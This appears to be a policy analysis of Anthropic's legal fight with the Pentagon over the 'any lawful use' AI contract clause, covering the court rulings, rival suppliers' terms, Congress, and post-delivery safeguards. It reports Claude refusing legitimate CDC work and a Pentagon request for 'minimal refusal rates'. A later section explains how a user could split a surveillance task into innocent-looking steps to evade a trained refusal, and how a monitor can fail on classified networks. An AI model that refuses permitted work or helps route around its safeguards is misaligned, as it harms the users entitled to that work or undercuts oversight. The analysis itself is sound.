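On due process, Lin held that the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work without first giving it a chance to respond. She thought advance notice would have mattered because Michael's memo was based on a misunderstanding of what Anthropic could do to a model after delivering it.

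Later events also made the security rationale hard to believe. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. News reports cited in Lin's ruling said that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos.

Anthropic's win was partial, because Lin rejected its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for the agencies that had taken no relevant action.

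### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the 2018 law. Anthropic admitted that it trained Claude to refuse some tasks. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The dispute over an overseas operation had then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

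Lin had looked at one such refusal and thought it unimportant. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But Katsas and Rao read the word "manipulate" in a way that did not require them to find that Anthropic had done anything wrong.

Bot Mutiny sets out the majority's reasoning. The 2018 law covers "any person" who may manipulate a product's design or operation to deny its function, and the majority held that no bad motive is required. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and if that training makes Claude decline a lawful military task, the Pentagon loses a function it wanted. The definition therefore "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

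Anthropic replied that it had no "kill switch" in the models the Pentagon was using. The majority answered that the Pentagon could not keep using AI systems "trapped in amber" and would need new versions, which Anthropic would train. By this reasoning, a supplier keeps control through training even if it cannot access a model after delivery.

The majority also accepted that the Pentagon had adequately considered less intrusive measures. In its view, the Pentagon could make a "clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude, which would have been slow, expensive and uncertain.

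Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach", Axios reported. In her dissent, she argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so should cover deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

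The majority has a respectable textual argument. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in 2010, and presumably meant something by the change. But the majority's reading is very broad. Every major AI developer trains its models to decline some requests, and every new version behaves differently from the last. If good motives are irrelevant, the definition could cover all the Pentagon's AI suppliers. The secretary could then choose which of them to exclude, limited mainly by the requirement that exclusion be necessary. Henderson's reading better explains why Congress put the power in a law about supply chain security.

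### Speech or refusal?

According to Bot Mutiny, the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, because that law has a narrower definition. The two rulings are harder to reconcile on the constitutional questions.

The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, and that the exclusion was "not based on the company's support for greater governmental regulation". The refusal itself may not count as speech. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that declining to sell on certain terms is conduct, even when the seller explains its principles. But it adds that a demand to change Claude might amount to compelled expression, because Claude is partly built out of written principles.

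The two courts reviewed different actions, so they disagree less than they seem to. The D.C. Circuit considered only the decision to remove Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, and the ultimatum of 24 February supports its view that Anthropic's refusal of a military contract term caused the removal. Lin also had to explain why Trump barred Anthropic from civilian agencies and why Hegseth tried to stop private companies from dealing with it. A wish to punish a critic explains those measures better than the refusal does. The refusal probably caused the exclusion, and anger at Anthropic's public stance probably made the punishment much broader.

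The two courts also disagreed about notice. The D.C. Circuit thought that the need to act quickly justified notifying Anthropic only after the decision. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, considered the company's response and refused on 3 June to reverse the decision. The majority held that Anthropic could no longer show it had lost anything by not being heard earlier. This reasoning is not very convincing, because an official who has already announced a "final" decision has a strong incentive to stand by it. The claim of urgency is also hard to reconcile with a six-month phase-out, although the Pentagon could answer that it had to stop relying on Claude immediately but could not remove it overnight.

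### What the Pentagon may do in any case

Neither ruling stops the Pentagon from choosing another supplier. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her order still lets it end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. The D.C. Circuit went further and let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its contractors' military work. Anthropic never claimed a right to the Pentagon's business, and Amodei had offered to help with the handover.

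The lawsuits are therefore about the penalty for refusing. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not make the Pentagon accept its two limits, because the Pentagon could buy from a company that accepts the clause. A victory would establish only that a company can refuse the clause without losing more than the contract.

### Where the cases stand

As of early December 2026, the section 4713 designation remains in force, but the section 3252 designation does not. The Pentagon says it has stopped using Claude, while contractors are less certain about their own use. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note on a law firm's website, reports that government lawyers in the California case conceded, among other things, that the section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers or as a general tool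 for writing military software. Those concessions did not cover the section 4713 designation. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises its main argument, that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

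Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Three cases are few, and full-court rehearings are rare, but Henderson's dissent and the majority's broad reading give the other judges good reasons to take this one. Anthropic could also go to the Supreme Court.

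In California, the government appealed Lin's temporary March order to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's final ruling in August has since replaced the March order, so the government would have to challenge the final ruling to restore the measures she struck down. It is not clear whether it has done so.

### What each outcome would teach other suppliers

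Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, but the company told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If a rival puts the possible loss at $2 billion and the chance that a refusal would provoke similar treatment at 5 per cent, its expected extra loss is 0.05 × $2 billion, or $100 million. That doubles the cost of refusing a $100 million contract. At a 50 per cent chance, the expected cost of refusing, including the lost contract, is $1.1 billion, or eleven times the contract's value.

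These figures are rough, since the billions are Anthropic's own estimate and include the effects of measures that Lin has struck down. But they show why the courts' decisions on punishment matter even to companies that were never going to depend on military sales. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any prior "findings or process".

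If both rulings stand, a supplier that refuses the Pentagon's terms could lose its military business, including sales through contractors, but would keep its civilian customers. A company with few defence sales could absorb that loss, but one that sells mainly through defence contractors could not and would have a strong reason to accept the terms. The D.C. Circuit majority also counted trained refusals as part of the risk, which would give suppliers a reason to remove them from their military models.

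If the full D.C. Circuit reversed on Henderson's grounds, refusal would be much safer for suppliers. They could openly insist on usage limits and expect to lose only the contract. But Anthropic would still have spent months under a designation because the court declined to suspend it in April, so a cautious company might sign anyway.

The government would gain most if higher courts overturned Lin's ruling and left the D.C. Circuit's in place. Depending on the courts' reasoning, a president might then be able to cut a company off from the whole federal government after a dispute with one department, a risk few suppliers would take over a single contract clause.

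If Lin's ruling survived on appeal, its effect on other suppliers would depend on which of her reasons the higher courts upheld. Her First Amendment finding protects a company that explains its refusal publicly, but would offer less protection to one that refuses quietly. If the courts upheld only that finding, suppliers would have a legal reason to conduct these disputes publicly, as Apple did. If they upheld her reading of section 3252, a company that kept quiet would be protected too, at least under that law.

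The two sides could also settle. They were still exchanging drafts in March, after the ban, and the government has since found uses for Anthropic's newer models. If the full D.C. Circuit agreed to a rehearing and the Pentagon then withdrew its designation, the judges might never decide the case, much as the Ninth Circuit never reheard Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules. Other suppliers would then know roughly what Anthropic had lost by refusing, but not whether the designation was legal.

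## The "any lawful use" clause and the argument over who sets the limits

The Pentagon can keep requiring AI companies to accept the "any lawful use" clause, whatever the higher courts decide about Anthropic. By May 2026, eight other companies had agreed to supply AI for its classified networks on lawful-use terms, and the General Services Administration (GSA) had drafted similar wording for civilian agencies. Within a few months, and without a vote in Congress, the clause became nearly standard in the Pentagon's AI agreements.

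### Hegseth's order of January 2026

In a strategy memorandum dated 9 January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to use AI models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He also gave the undersecretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to make "any lawful use" a standard term in every contract "through which AI services are procured".

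The words "through which" matter because the military gets some of its AI inside other companies' products. Claude, for example, reached the Maven Smart System through Palantir. A contractor that promises the Pentagon any lawful use of such a system will want the same promise from the model's developer, because without it the contractor may be unable to keep its own. The clause can therefore affect a developer that has never negotiated with the military.

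*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) traces the dispute with Anthropic to this memorandum, but the court record suggests that the demand came first. The Pentagon had told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to accept "all lawful uses", so Hegseth was probably extending to every supplier a demand that officials had already made of Anthropic. Officials also gave Anthropic a deadline of 27 February, more than four months before the memorandum's own deadline.

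Two other orders in the memorandum affect how easily a supplier can resist. Hegseth told programme managers to build AI systems from parts they can replace quickly, which makes it easier to drop a company that refuses a term. He also wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. That deadline increases the Pentagon's dependence on the suppliers it keeps, and helps explain why it wanted their restrictions removed in advance.

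OpenAI reached its agreement on the day of Anthropic's deadline. Every later supplier therefore had to choose between a term that one rival had accepted and a penalty that another was suffering. Suppliers had little reason to think that holding out would bring better terms, and this expectation, one of Arthur's sources of self-reinforcement, favoured the Pentagon.

A new defence secretary could withdraw the memorandum in a day. Signed contracts will last longer because someone has to renegotiate them, and a successor with other priorities may not bother unless the clause has caused trouble.

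### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains extracts from the company's contract. They allow the Pentagon to use its models "for all lawful purposes" but add limits that mostly depend on other rules. The models will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon may not use them for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", a phrase the contract ties to a list of existing surveillance laws. It may use them in domestic law enforcement only as far as the law permits, including the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing.

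The company also announced three "red lines" in much plainer terms: no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon drew criticism. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March the company announced new wording barring the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon accepted that the ban covers deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. It also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a separate agreement.

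Tillipman objects that these changes came from public backlash rather than formal legal review. That criticism of the process is fair, but the backlash is also evidence of a norm by Finnemore and Sikkink's test. OpenAI had won the contract and still felt it had to explain itself and ask for more.

### What the other suppliers agreed to

It is harder to establish what OpenAI's rivals accepted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents the news site obtained through a lawsuit. The documents cover the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February has a section on "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. None of the released documents for Google or xAI has such a section.

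OpenAI may have negotiated more protection than the others, but the comparison is between its newer agreement and its rivals' older ones, because the government had not yet released the other companies' papers for classified networks.

Google has not published its April 2026 agreement, and the Pentagon probably has no enforceable duty to follow the limits in it. Less is known about xAI's terms. Altman told his staff that one competitor, presumably xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". He was predicting what a rival would do while defending his own deal, so his remark is poor evidence of xAI's terms.

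In May, according to DW, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models. Oracle joined soon afterwards, bringing the total to eight. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* quotes the announced purpose as "lawful operational use" and presumes that the other seven accepted OpenAI's terms. The guess is reasonable, because OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer those terms to every AI company.

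Two other reports make it less likely that all eight signed the same text. The Miami Herald reports that a Pentagon official told reporters some companies had active contracts while others had agreements but not yet formal contracts. Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026) reports that one supplier said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations. The Pentagon could therefore announce that most of the industry had accepted the principle before some of the companies had formal contracts.

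| Supplier | Permitted use | Other limits made public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | "all lawful purposes" | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with bought data; no independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Google | Any lawful purpose | Language against mass domestic surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
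| SpaceX, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle | "lawful operational use" | No company-by-company terms published |
| Anthropic | Refused the clause | Wanted binding bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons |

### What "lawful" leaves out

An "any lawful use" clause permits any use that no law addresses. When a statute already forbids a use, the word "lawful" adds little, except perhaps a right for the supplier to end the contract over a violation.

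The main American rule on autonomous weapons, for example, is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive requires reviews and testing but does not ban autonomous weapons.

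Officials might let a ship's defences fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. If no law or policy then required human control, the sentence in OpenAI's contract would not forbid its model from directing those defences, though OpenAI's public red line would. The contract therefore protects the red line only as far as the Pentagon's own policy does, and OpenAI relies on technical safeguards for the rest.

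Hegseth's memorandum could make that policy less reliable. He set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, and he listed testing and certification rules among the obstacles to remove. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, so the board may be able to waive it. Nobody has reported that the board has waived any part of the directive, and such a waiver would be controversial, but the contract's wording does not rule one out.

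Defense One (2026) explains that under the clause in January's strategy, a military use of AI has to meet only the legal standard that applies to force in general, and no longer a higher standard specific to AI. A defender of the clause could answer that the law of war already requires commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever weapon they use. This is a good answer if the system behaves as its operators expect, but it helps less if the main problem is an unreliable model, because the general rules depend on commanders understanding what the weapon will do.

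OpenAI's surveillance terms are stronger than its weapons terms, at least since March. American law does not clearly stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The March wording explicitly covers such data, so it appears to forbid something the law allows.

Tillipman is more doubtful because the new sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws". She thinks that phrase could make the ban depend on what those laws already prohibit, as the Pentagon interprets them. The first sentence can be read that way, but the reading fits badly with the sentence on bought data, which would then have almost no effect.

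Her objection to the word "intentionally" is harder to answer. An analyst might ask a model to map the contacts of a suspected foreign agent, and the model might return detailed profiles of thirty Americans whose phones were often nearby. The analyst wanted information about the foreigner. Whether this counts as domestic surveillance depends on how the Pentagon describes the task, unless the contract defines the term or has rules for such results. The published extracts contain no such definition or rules.

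### Whether a contract can freeze the law

A supplier that relies on existing law has to worry that a later government will change it. OpenAI says its contract avoids this problem because it refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". If the rules became looser, the Pentagon would still have to follow the old ones when it used OpenAI's models.

In principle, two parties can make the text of a regulation as it stood on a certain date a term of their contract, and that term continues to bind them after the government repeals the regulation. Lawyers usually do this by identifying the version they mean.

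The published extracts identify a version only once, citing Directive 3000.09 as "dtd 25 January 2023" in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment. The sentence about human control has no date and refers to whatever "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires. The extracts also cite the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but those years are part of the statutes' names, and Congress has amended both many times. An arbitrator or a judge could reasonably conclude that the parties meant the current versions.

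Other parts of the contract may settle the matter. As Tillipman says, the public cannot assess how the freeze operates without the full agreement. Based on the published text, the claim is fairly convincing for weapons testing but much less so for human control and surveillance.

A contract that froze the law as it stood on a given date would also preserve its gaps. The law of February 2026 did not clearly cover purchased data, which is why OpenAI needed the March amendment. Officials could also still change how they interpret the frozen law. Government lawyers could decide in 2028 that the same statute permits something they had thought illegal in 2026, without any change to the contract.

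The Pentagon could also escape frozen terms by ending the contract and buying from a company whose terms follow current law. The freeze is therefore most useful to OpenAI while its models are hard to replace, which is also when OpenAI would least need it for bargaining.

### Civilian agencies and the October guidance

The GSA's draft, as Tillipman describes it, would extend the "any lawful" standard to civilian purchases. It would also go further than Hegseth's clause by stopping AI systems from refusing work "based on the Contractor's or Service Provider's discretionary policies". A supplier could accept the Pentagon's clause and still sell a model that declines some requests, but those refusals might break the contract under the GSA's wording.

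The draft was public by March 2026, but it is unclear whether the GSA has adopted it. Adoption would require more companies to decide whether to accept the clause, because many that do no weapons work sell software to civilian agencies. It would also make the surveillance question more pressing, because civilian departments enforce immigration law, collect taxes and run benefit programmes, and so mostly analyse data about people in the United States.

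The Pentagon's latest general guidance on buying AI covers Hegseth's request for models free of "ideological 'tuning'", which he made in the same paragraph of his January memorandum as the lawful-use order. On 20 October John Tenaglia, who directs the Pentagon's contracting policy, issued templates for carrying out President Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI". *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon must get enough information from a contractor to judge whether a language model meets two principles. The model must be truthful, and its developer must not have deliberately built partisan or ideological judgments into its answers.

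Tenaglia supplied a form for choosing what a supplier must disclose, along with standard wording for bid requests and contracts. Officials may adapt the text to the purchase, but they must comply with the White House's directives. Harper's account does not include a lawful-use clause among the templates. The two principles do not obviously rule out usage limits, since a model can decline to choose targets without lying or taking a party's side.

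The guidance shows how one official's policy becomes routine. A contracting officer who has a standard paragraph will usually paste it in, and a supplier that has accepted it once will find it hard to justify objecting the next time. If the Pentagon also issues the lawful-use clause as a standard paragraph, a defence secretary will no longer need to argue for it company by company.

### The case for elected officials

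Altman accepted much of the Pentagon's and the America First Policy Institute's argument that military decisions belong with officials who answer to voters. He told OpenAI's staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions," and said the Pentagon wanted the company's technical expertise but not its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea.

The argument is persuasive for decisions made during an operation. A commander cannot pause a battle while a supplier considers the ethics of the next strike, and an official who can be dismissed should be responsible for those decisions.

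This argument is less persuasive about terms that both sides negotiate beforehand. A company does not take command of anything by declining to sell a product for some purpose, because the government can buy elsewhere or ask Congress for the power to compel the company. Voters also cannot hold officials responsible for uses they never hear about, and most of the relevant systems are classified. The congressional committees that oversee the military can learn more but cannot tell the public what they find. Under the clause, the officials who want to use the model are normally also the first to decide whether that use is lawful.

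### The case for suppliers

Anthropic's wish to keep its own terms was less unusual than the Pentagon made it sound, because suppliers routinely restrict how customers use their products. For many years Sun Microsystems warned in its licence for the programming language Java that the software was not designed for running nuclear facilities. Federal purchasing rules have long required agencies to buy commercial software under the licence offered to the public, provided that the licence is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs.

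Companies have also refused to allow legal uses that a government wanted. In 2016 Pfizer tightened its controls on seven drugs to keep them out of executions, after other manufacturers had taken similar steps. Executions became harder to arrange but continued. Some states bought drugs from small pharmacies and passed laws to keep the sellers' names secret, and Alabama began using nitrogen gas in 2024. The manufacturers' limits were only partly effective against determined governments, even though almost every large supplier kept them.

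A limit on a drug is also easier to apply than a limit on a general-purpose AI model. A drug manufacturer can refuse to ship to prisons, but a model may help with thousands of tasks, only a few of which break the company's limits. To apply those limits case by case, an AI company would need to know what the military was doing, and often it does not. According to The Intercept, Amodei said he did not know whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

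Customers and citizens also cannot be sure that a supplier will keep its limits. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all loosened their military rules within 13 months once there was business to win. Someone who thinks mass surveillance is dangerous should want a safeguard that does not depend on one company's revenue.

Suppliers can also influence military policy by advising the Pentagon, so a company that has given up its veto can still argue for limits. All four 2025 agreements ask the companies to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, forecast risks and join simulated exercises, and Google was to lead seminars on "responsible AI". After February, the Pentagon also planned a working group with AI developers and cloud companies.

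Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest because companies are assessing the risks of products they want to sell. She would prefer independent assessments. She seems right that the Pentagon shouldn't rely on suppliers alone, though it would be foolish not to ask the developers how their models fail.

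Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, doubts the companies' limits because of the same papers. She notes that the companies signed contracts mentioning "autonomous systems" long before they publicly defended their red lines on autonomous weapons. But an autonomous system can be a supply truck or a program that sorts email, so the phrase alone does not show that any company broke its own rule.

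### Tillipman's case against regulation by contract

Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks both sides are fighting over the wrong instrument. She calls the present system "regulation by contract". A contract binds only the parties that signed it, and they can rewrite it in a weekend, whereas a statute applies to everyone, follows a public debate and stays in force until a legislature changes it. She would leave questions of domestic surveillance, lethal targeting and intelligence oversight to Congress and the courts.

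Her argument depends partly on how US government contracts work. Under an ordinary federal contract, the government can order changes or end the agreement whenever that suits it. A supplier that thinks the government has broken the terms must usually keep working and claim compensation later. Any compensation would come after the government had already used the model in the disputed way.

Many AI deals seem to have a different legal form. Anthropic's 2025 agreement was an "other transaction", a flexible agreement outside the main federal purchasing rules. The statute that normally governs contract disputes does not apply to it, so the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. If a model reaches the military inside another company's product, the developer's rights may come from a private contract with that company rather than an agreement with the Pentagon.

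In theory, flexibility could help a supplier by letting it ask for the right to suspend service during a dispute, which an ordinary federal contract would be unlikely to include. But the supplier would need considerable bargaining power to get that right, and the Pentagon has used the threat of exclusion and a list of willing rivals to reduce that power.

Ending the contract is a poor safeguard too. It stops all uses, including the ones the supplier approves of, and it comes after the violation. The supplier may also be unable to end it. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep the model until it had a replacement.

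The weakness in her position is that Congress can be much slower than a supplier. OpenAI obtained a restriction on bought data three days after signing. In April 2024 the House passed a bill that would have stopped the police and intelligence agencies from buying much of this data without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it. If suppliers stop asking for limits and wait for Congress, there may be no limits for years.

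Officials would still be the first to interpret a new statute, but inspectors general, courts and congressional committees would have a public text to hold them to. They have no such text when the limit is in a confidential contract. Contract limits are therefore more useful as a temporary measure than as a substitute for law.

The clause gives Congress more influence than the fight over it might suggest. Suppliers have agreed to lawful uses, so if Congress prohibits a use, their contracts no longer cover it. One statute could change what all of these contracts allow, including those of companies that never asked for a limit.

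### What Congress has proposed

Congress has so far enacted very little that restricts the military's use of AI. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees when it changes Directive 3000.09, and a 2024 law requires yearly reports on autonomous weapons it has approved or deployed. Both laws help keep lawmakers informed but don't limit what the Pentagon does.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027, the annual law that sets military policy. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text would turn the directive's phrase about human judgment into law and give it more definite content. An autonomous weapon would have to:

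- let human operators supervise it, and step in or shut it down
- have a fail-safe that allows manual control
- give its operators enough data to monitor it
- keep records of how it selected targets.

The draft would also write the existing review process into law, require realistic testing and create a record of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would check that the weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which might leave it too few staff to do the checks.

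The only complete ban would be on using AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had also proposed banning the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, but the committee did not include that.

These rules are weaker than the limit Anthropic wanted, which was to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons for now. The committee accepted lethal autonomous weapons in general, urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and mostly regulated how the weapons should work. But the testing and monitoring rules may be nearly as valuable for addressing Anthropic's argument about reliability, because they would apply to every supplier's model.

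The committee did less on domestic surveillance. It mainly followed a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which was less specific about protecting Americans than proposals from other Democratic senators. If the text became law unchanged, the Pentagon could probably keep treating most analysis of purchased data as lawful, except where a contract such as OpenAI's forbids it.

The Republican majority accepted the AI provisions into the draft, so the bill's difficulties come from other disputes. MeriTalk reported that the committees approved their versions by 44 to 12 in the House and 18 to 9 in the Senate. Senate Democrats then blocked the Senate's version in July because of the war in Iran. The House passed its version on 22 July by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). House Republicans had also arranged to attach a disputed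 voter identification bill, which Senate leaders said they did not have the votes to pass.

The full Senate had not passed its version of the 2027 defense authorization bill by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to put strong limits in the final text. By early December, there was no sign that the bill had become law.

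Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for more than six decades, often in December, so a late agreement would not be surprising. The two chambers would have to settle on one text, and negotiators could drop or weaken the AI provisions. If the chambers do not finish before this Congress ends in early January, the bill dies and the next Congress, with a Democratic majority in the Senate, will have to start again.

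## What gives a usage limit force after the model is delivered

Congress has not yet written limits that bind every AI supplier, so a ban on domestic surveillance is still mostly negotiated between one company and the Pentagon. Anthropic's military terms included such a ban. But once the company had delivered Claude Gov, its national security model, it had no technical means of enforcing the ban and would probably not have noticed a breach.

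Suppose an analyst at a Pentagon agency has bought location records for several million American phones and asks a model to list everyone who attended a series of protests, with their home addresses and regular contacts. A contractual ban on mass domestic surveillance ought to cover this request, but several other things also affect whether the analyst gets an answer.

| Safeguard | What it can detect | What it can stop | How it can fail on a classified network |
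| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract wording | Nothing by itself | Uses by officials who choose to obey it | The supplier never learns of a breach |
| Training the model to refuse | Requests that look forbidden | A single answer | Users split the task into innocent-looking steps, or the buyer orders a model that refuses less |
| Automated monitoring | Suspicious requests, and patterns across many of them | A single answer, if the monitor can block | The supplier cannot see the alerts |
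| Running the model on the supplier's own cloud | How much each customer uses | All use | The buyer insists on its own servers |
| Company staff on site | The purpose of projects they work on | Little, beyond objecting or reporting | Secrecy rules keep them from telling their employer |
| A right to suspend service | Nothing by itself | All use, or one part of it | The supplier has no switch, or the government forbids it to use one |

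### What Anthropic could see of Claude Gov

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in August in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a limited monitor, which recorded a risk score for each prompt but could not block anything. Anthropic could see neither the scores nor the prompts. The monitor might have given the analyst's request a high score that Anthropic could not see, while Claude kept answering.

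Once Anthropic handed the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, its role ended, and it could not access, change or shut down the model. It could alter Claude's behaviour only by training a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies would test before approving. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these tests, which used prompts that resembled real tasks. Lin therefore called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

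Most of this evidence came from Anthropic's executives, who wanted to show that the company could not sabotage a military operation. But the government had a strong incentive to contradict them and offered no evidence that they were wrong.

Anthropic therefore depended on others to find out how the military used Claude. According to *The Intercept*, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. This use did not necessarily break the ban on lethal autonomous warfare, since people may have approved every strike, but Anthropic had no direct way to check.

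### What a trained refusal can catch

Training is the only technical safeguard that stays with a model wherever it runs. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse specific tasks, such as making chemical or biological weapons, and to follow general principles. In evidence that the D.C. Circuit quoted, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said these principles included respect for "individual privacy and political freedom". A model with that training might well refuse the analyst's request. Claude Gov may have been more willing. When Anthropic launched it in June 2025, the company advertised that it refused less when working with classified material.

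An analyst could also get around a refusal without meaning to. The analyst might first ask which devices were near certain coordinates on certain dates, then where each device is usually located overnight, and then which names match those addresses. An analyst tracking a foreign militia would ask the same questions. If the file contains only device numbers, the model may have no way to detect that the phones belong to Americans.

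A model can also refuse too much, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found with commercial Claude. A military analyst who asks for a summary of a captured bomb-making manual could be refused too. The Pentagon can therefore reasonably want fewer refusals, even if it intends to respect every limit in the contract.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The document defined these as models that are designed for national security uses and "have minimal refusal rates". It did not specify which requests the models should stop refusing, and the released text made no exception for surveillance or weapons.

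OpenAI says it never agreed to this. Its spokesperson said the document was an earlier draft by the department, which removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

There are reasons to doubt that the document was only a draft. The Intercept requested final contracts and asked the Pentagon to leave out drafts, and none of the papers it received was marked as one. A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a contract version with the same number, P00003. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised the correct one, without giving a date.

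OpenAI's explanation is still plausible, because two drafts can carry the same version number during a negotiation, and government offices sometimes release the wrong file. The Intercept also discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. Publishing the signed version would settle the matter, but neither side had done so when The Intercept reported the story in September. The 27 February contract for classified networks has a section on "Mission Models" with the same heading, but the government blacked out all of its text.

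OpenAI's account confirms that the Pentagon asked for the wording, so only OpenAI's answer is in dispute. Heidy Khlaaf thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model being used". It could also have been a badly worded request to stop needless refusals. But a buyer who wanted only that could have asked for few refusals of permitted tasks, which would have left the supplier's limits in place.

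### OpenAI's cloud and classifiers

OpenAI said its February agreement was stronger than those of rivals that, in its view, relied mainly on usage policies. Its models would run only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" that OpenAI would operate and update. The stack includes classifiers, which are programs that score requests or answers for signs of forbidden use. OpenAI said this design would let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

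If the system works as described, OpenAI could notice the analyst's request, perhaps block it, and add a new rule without training a new model. Anthropic lacked these abilities with Claude Gov.

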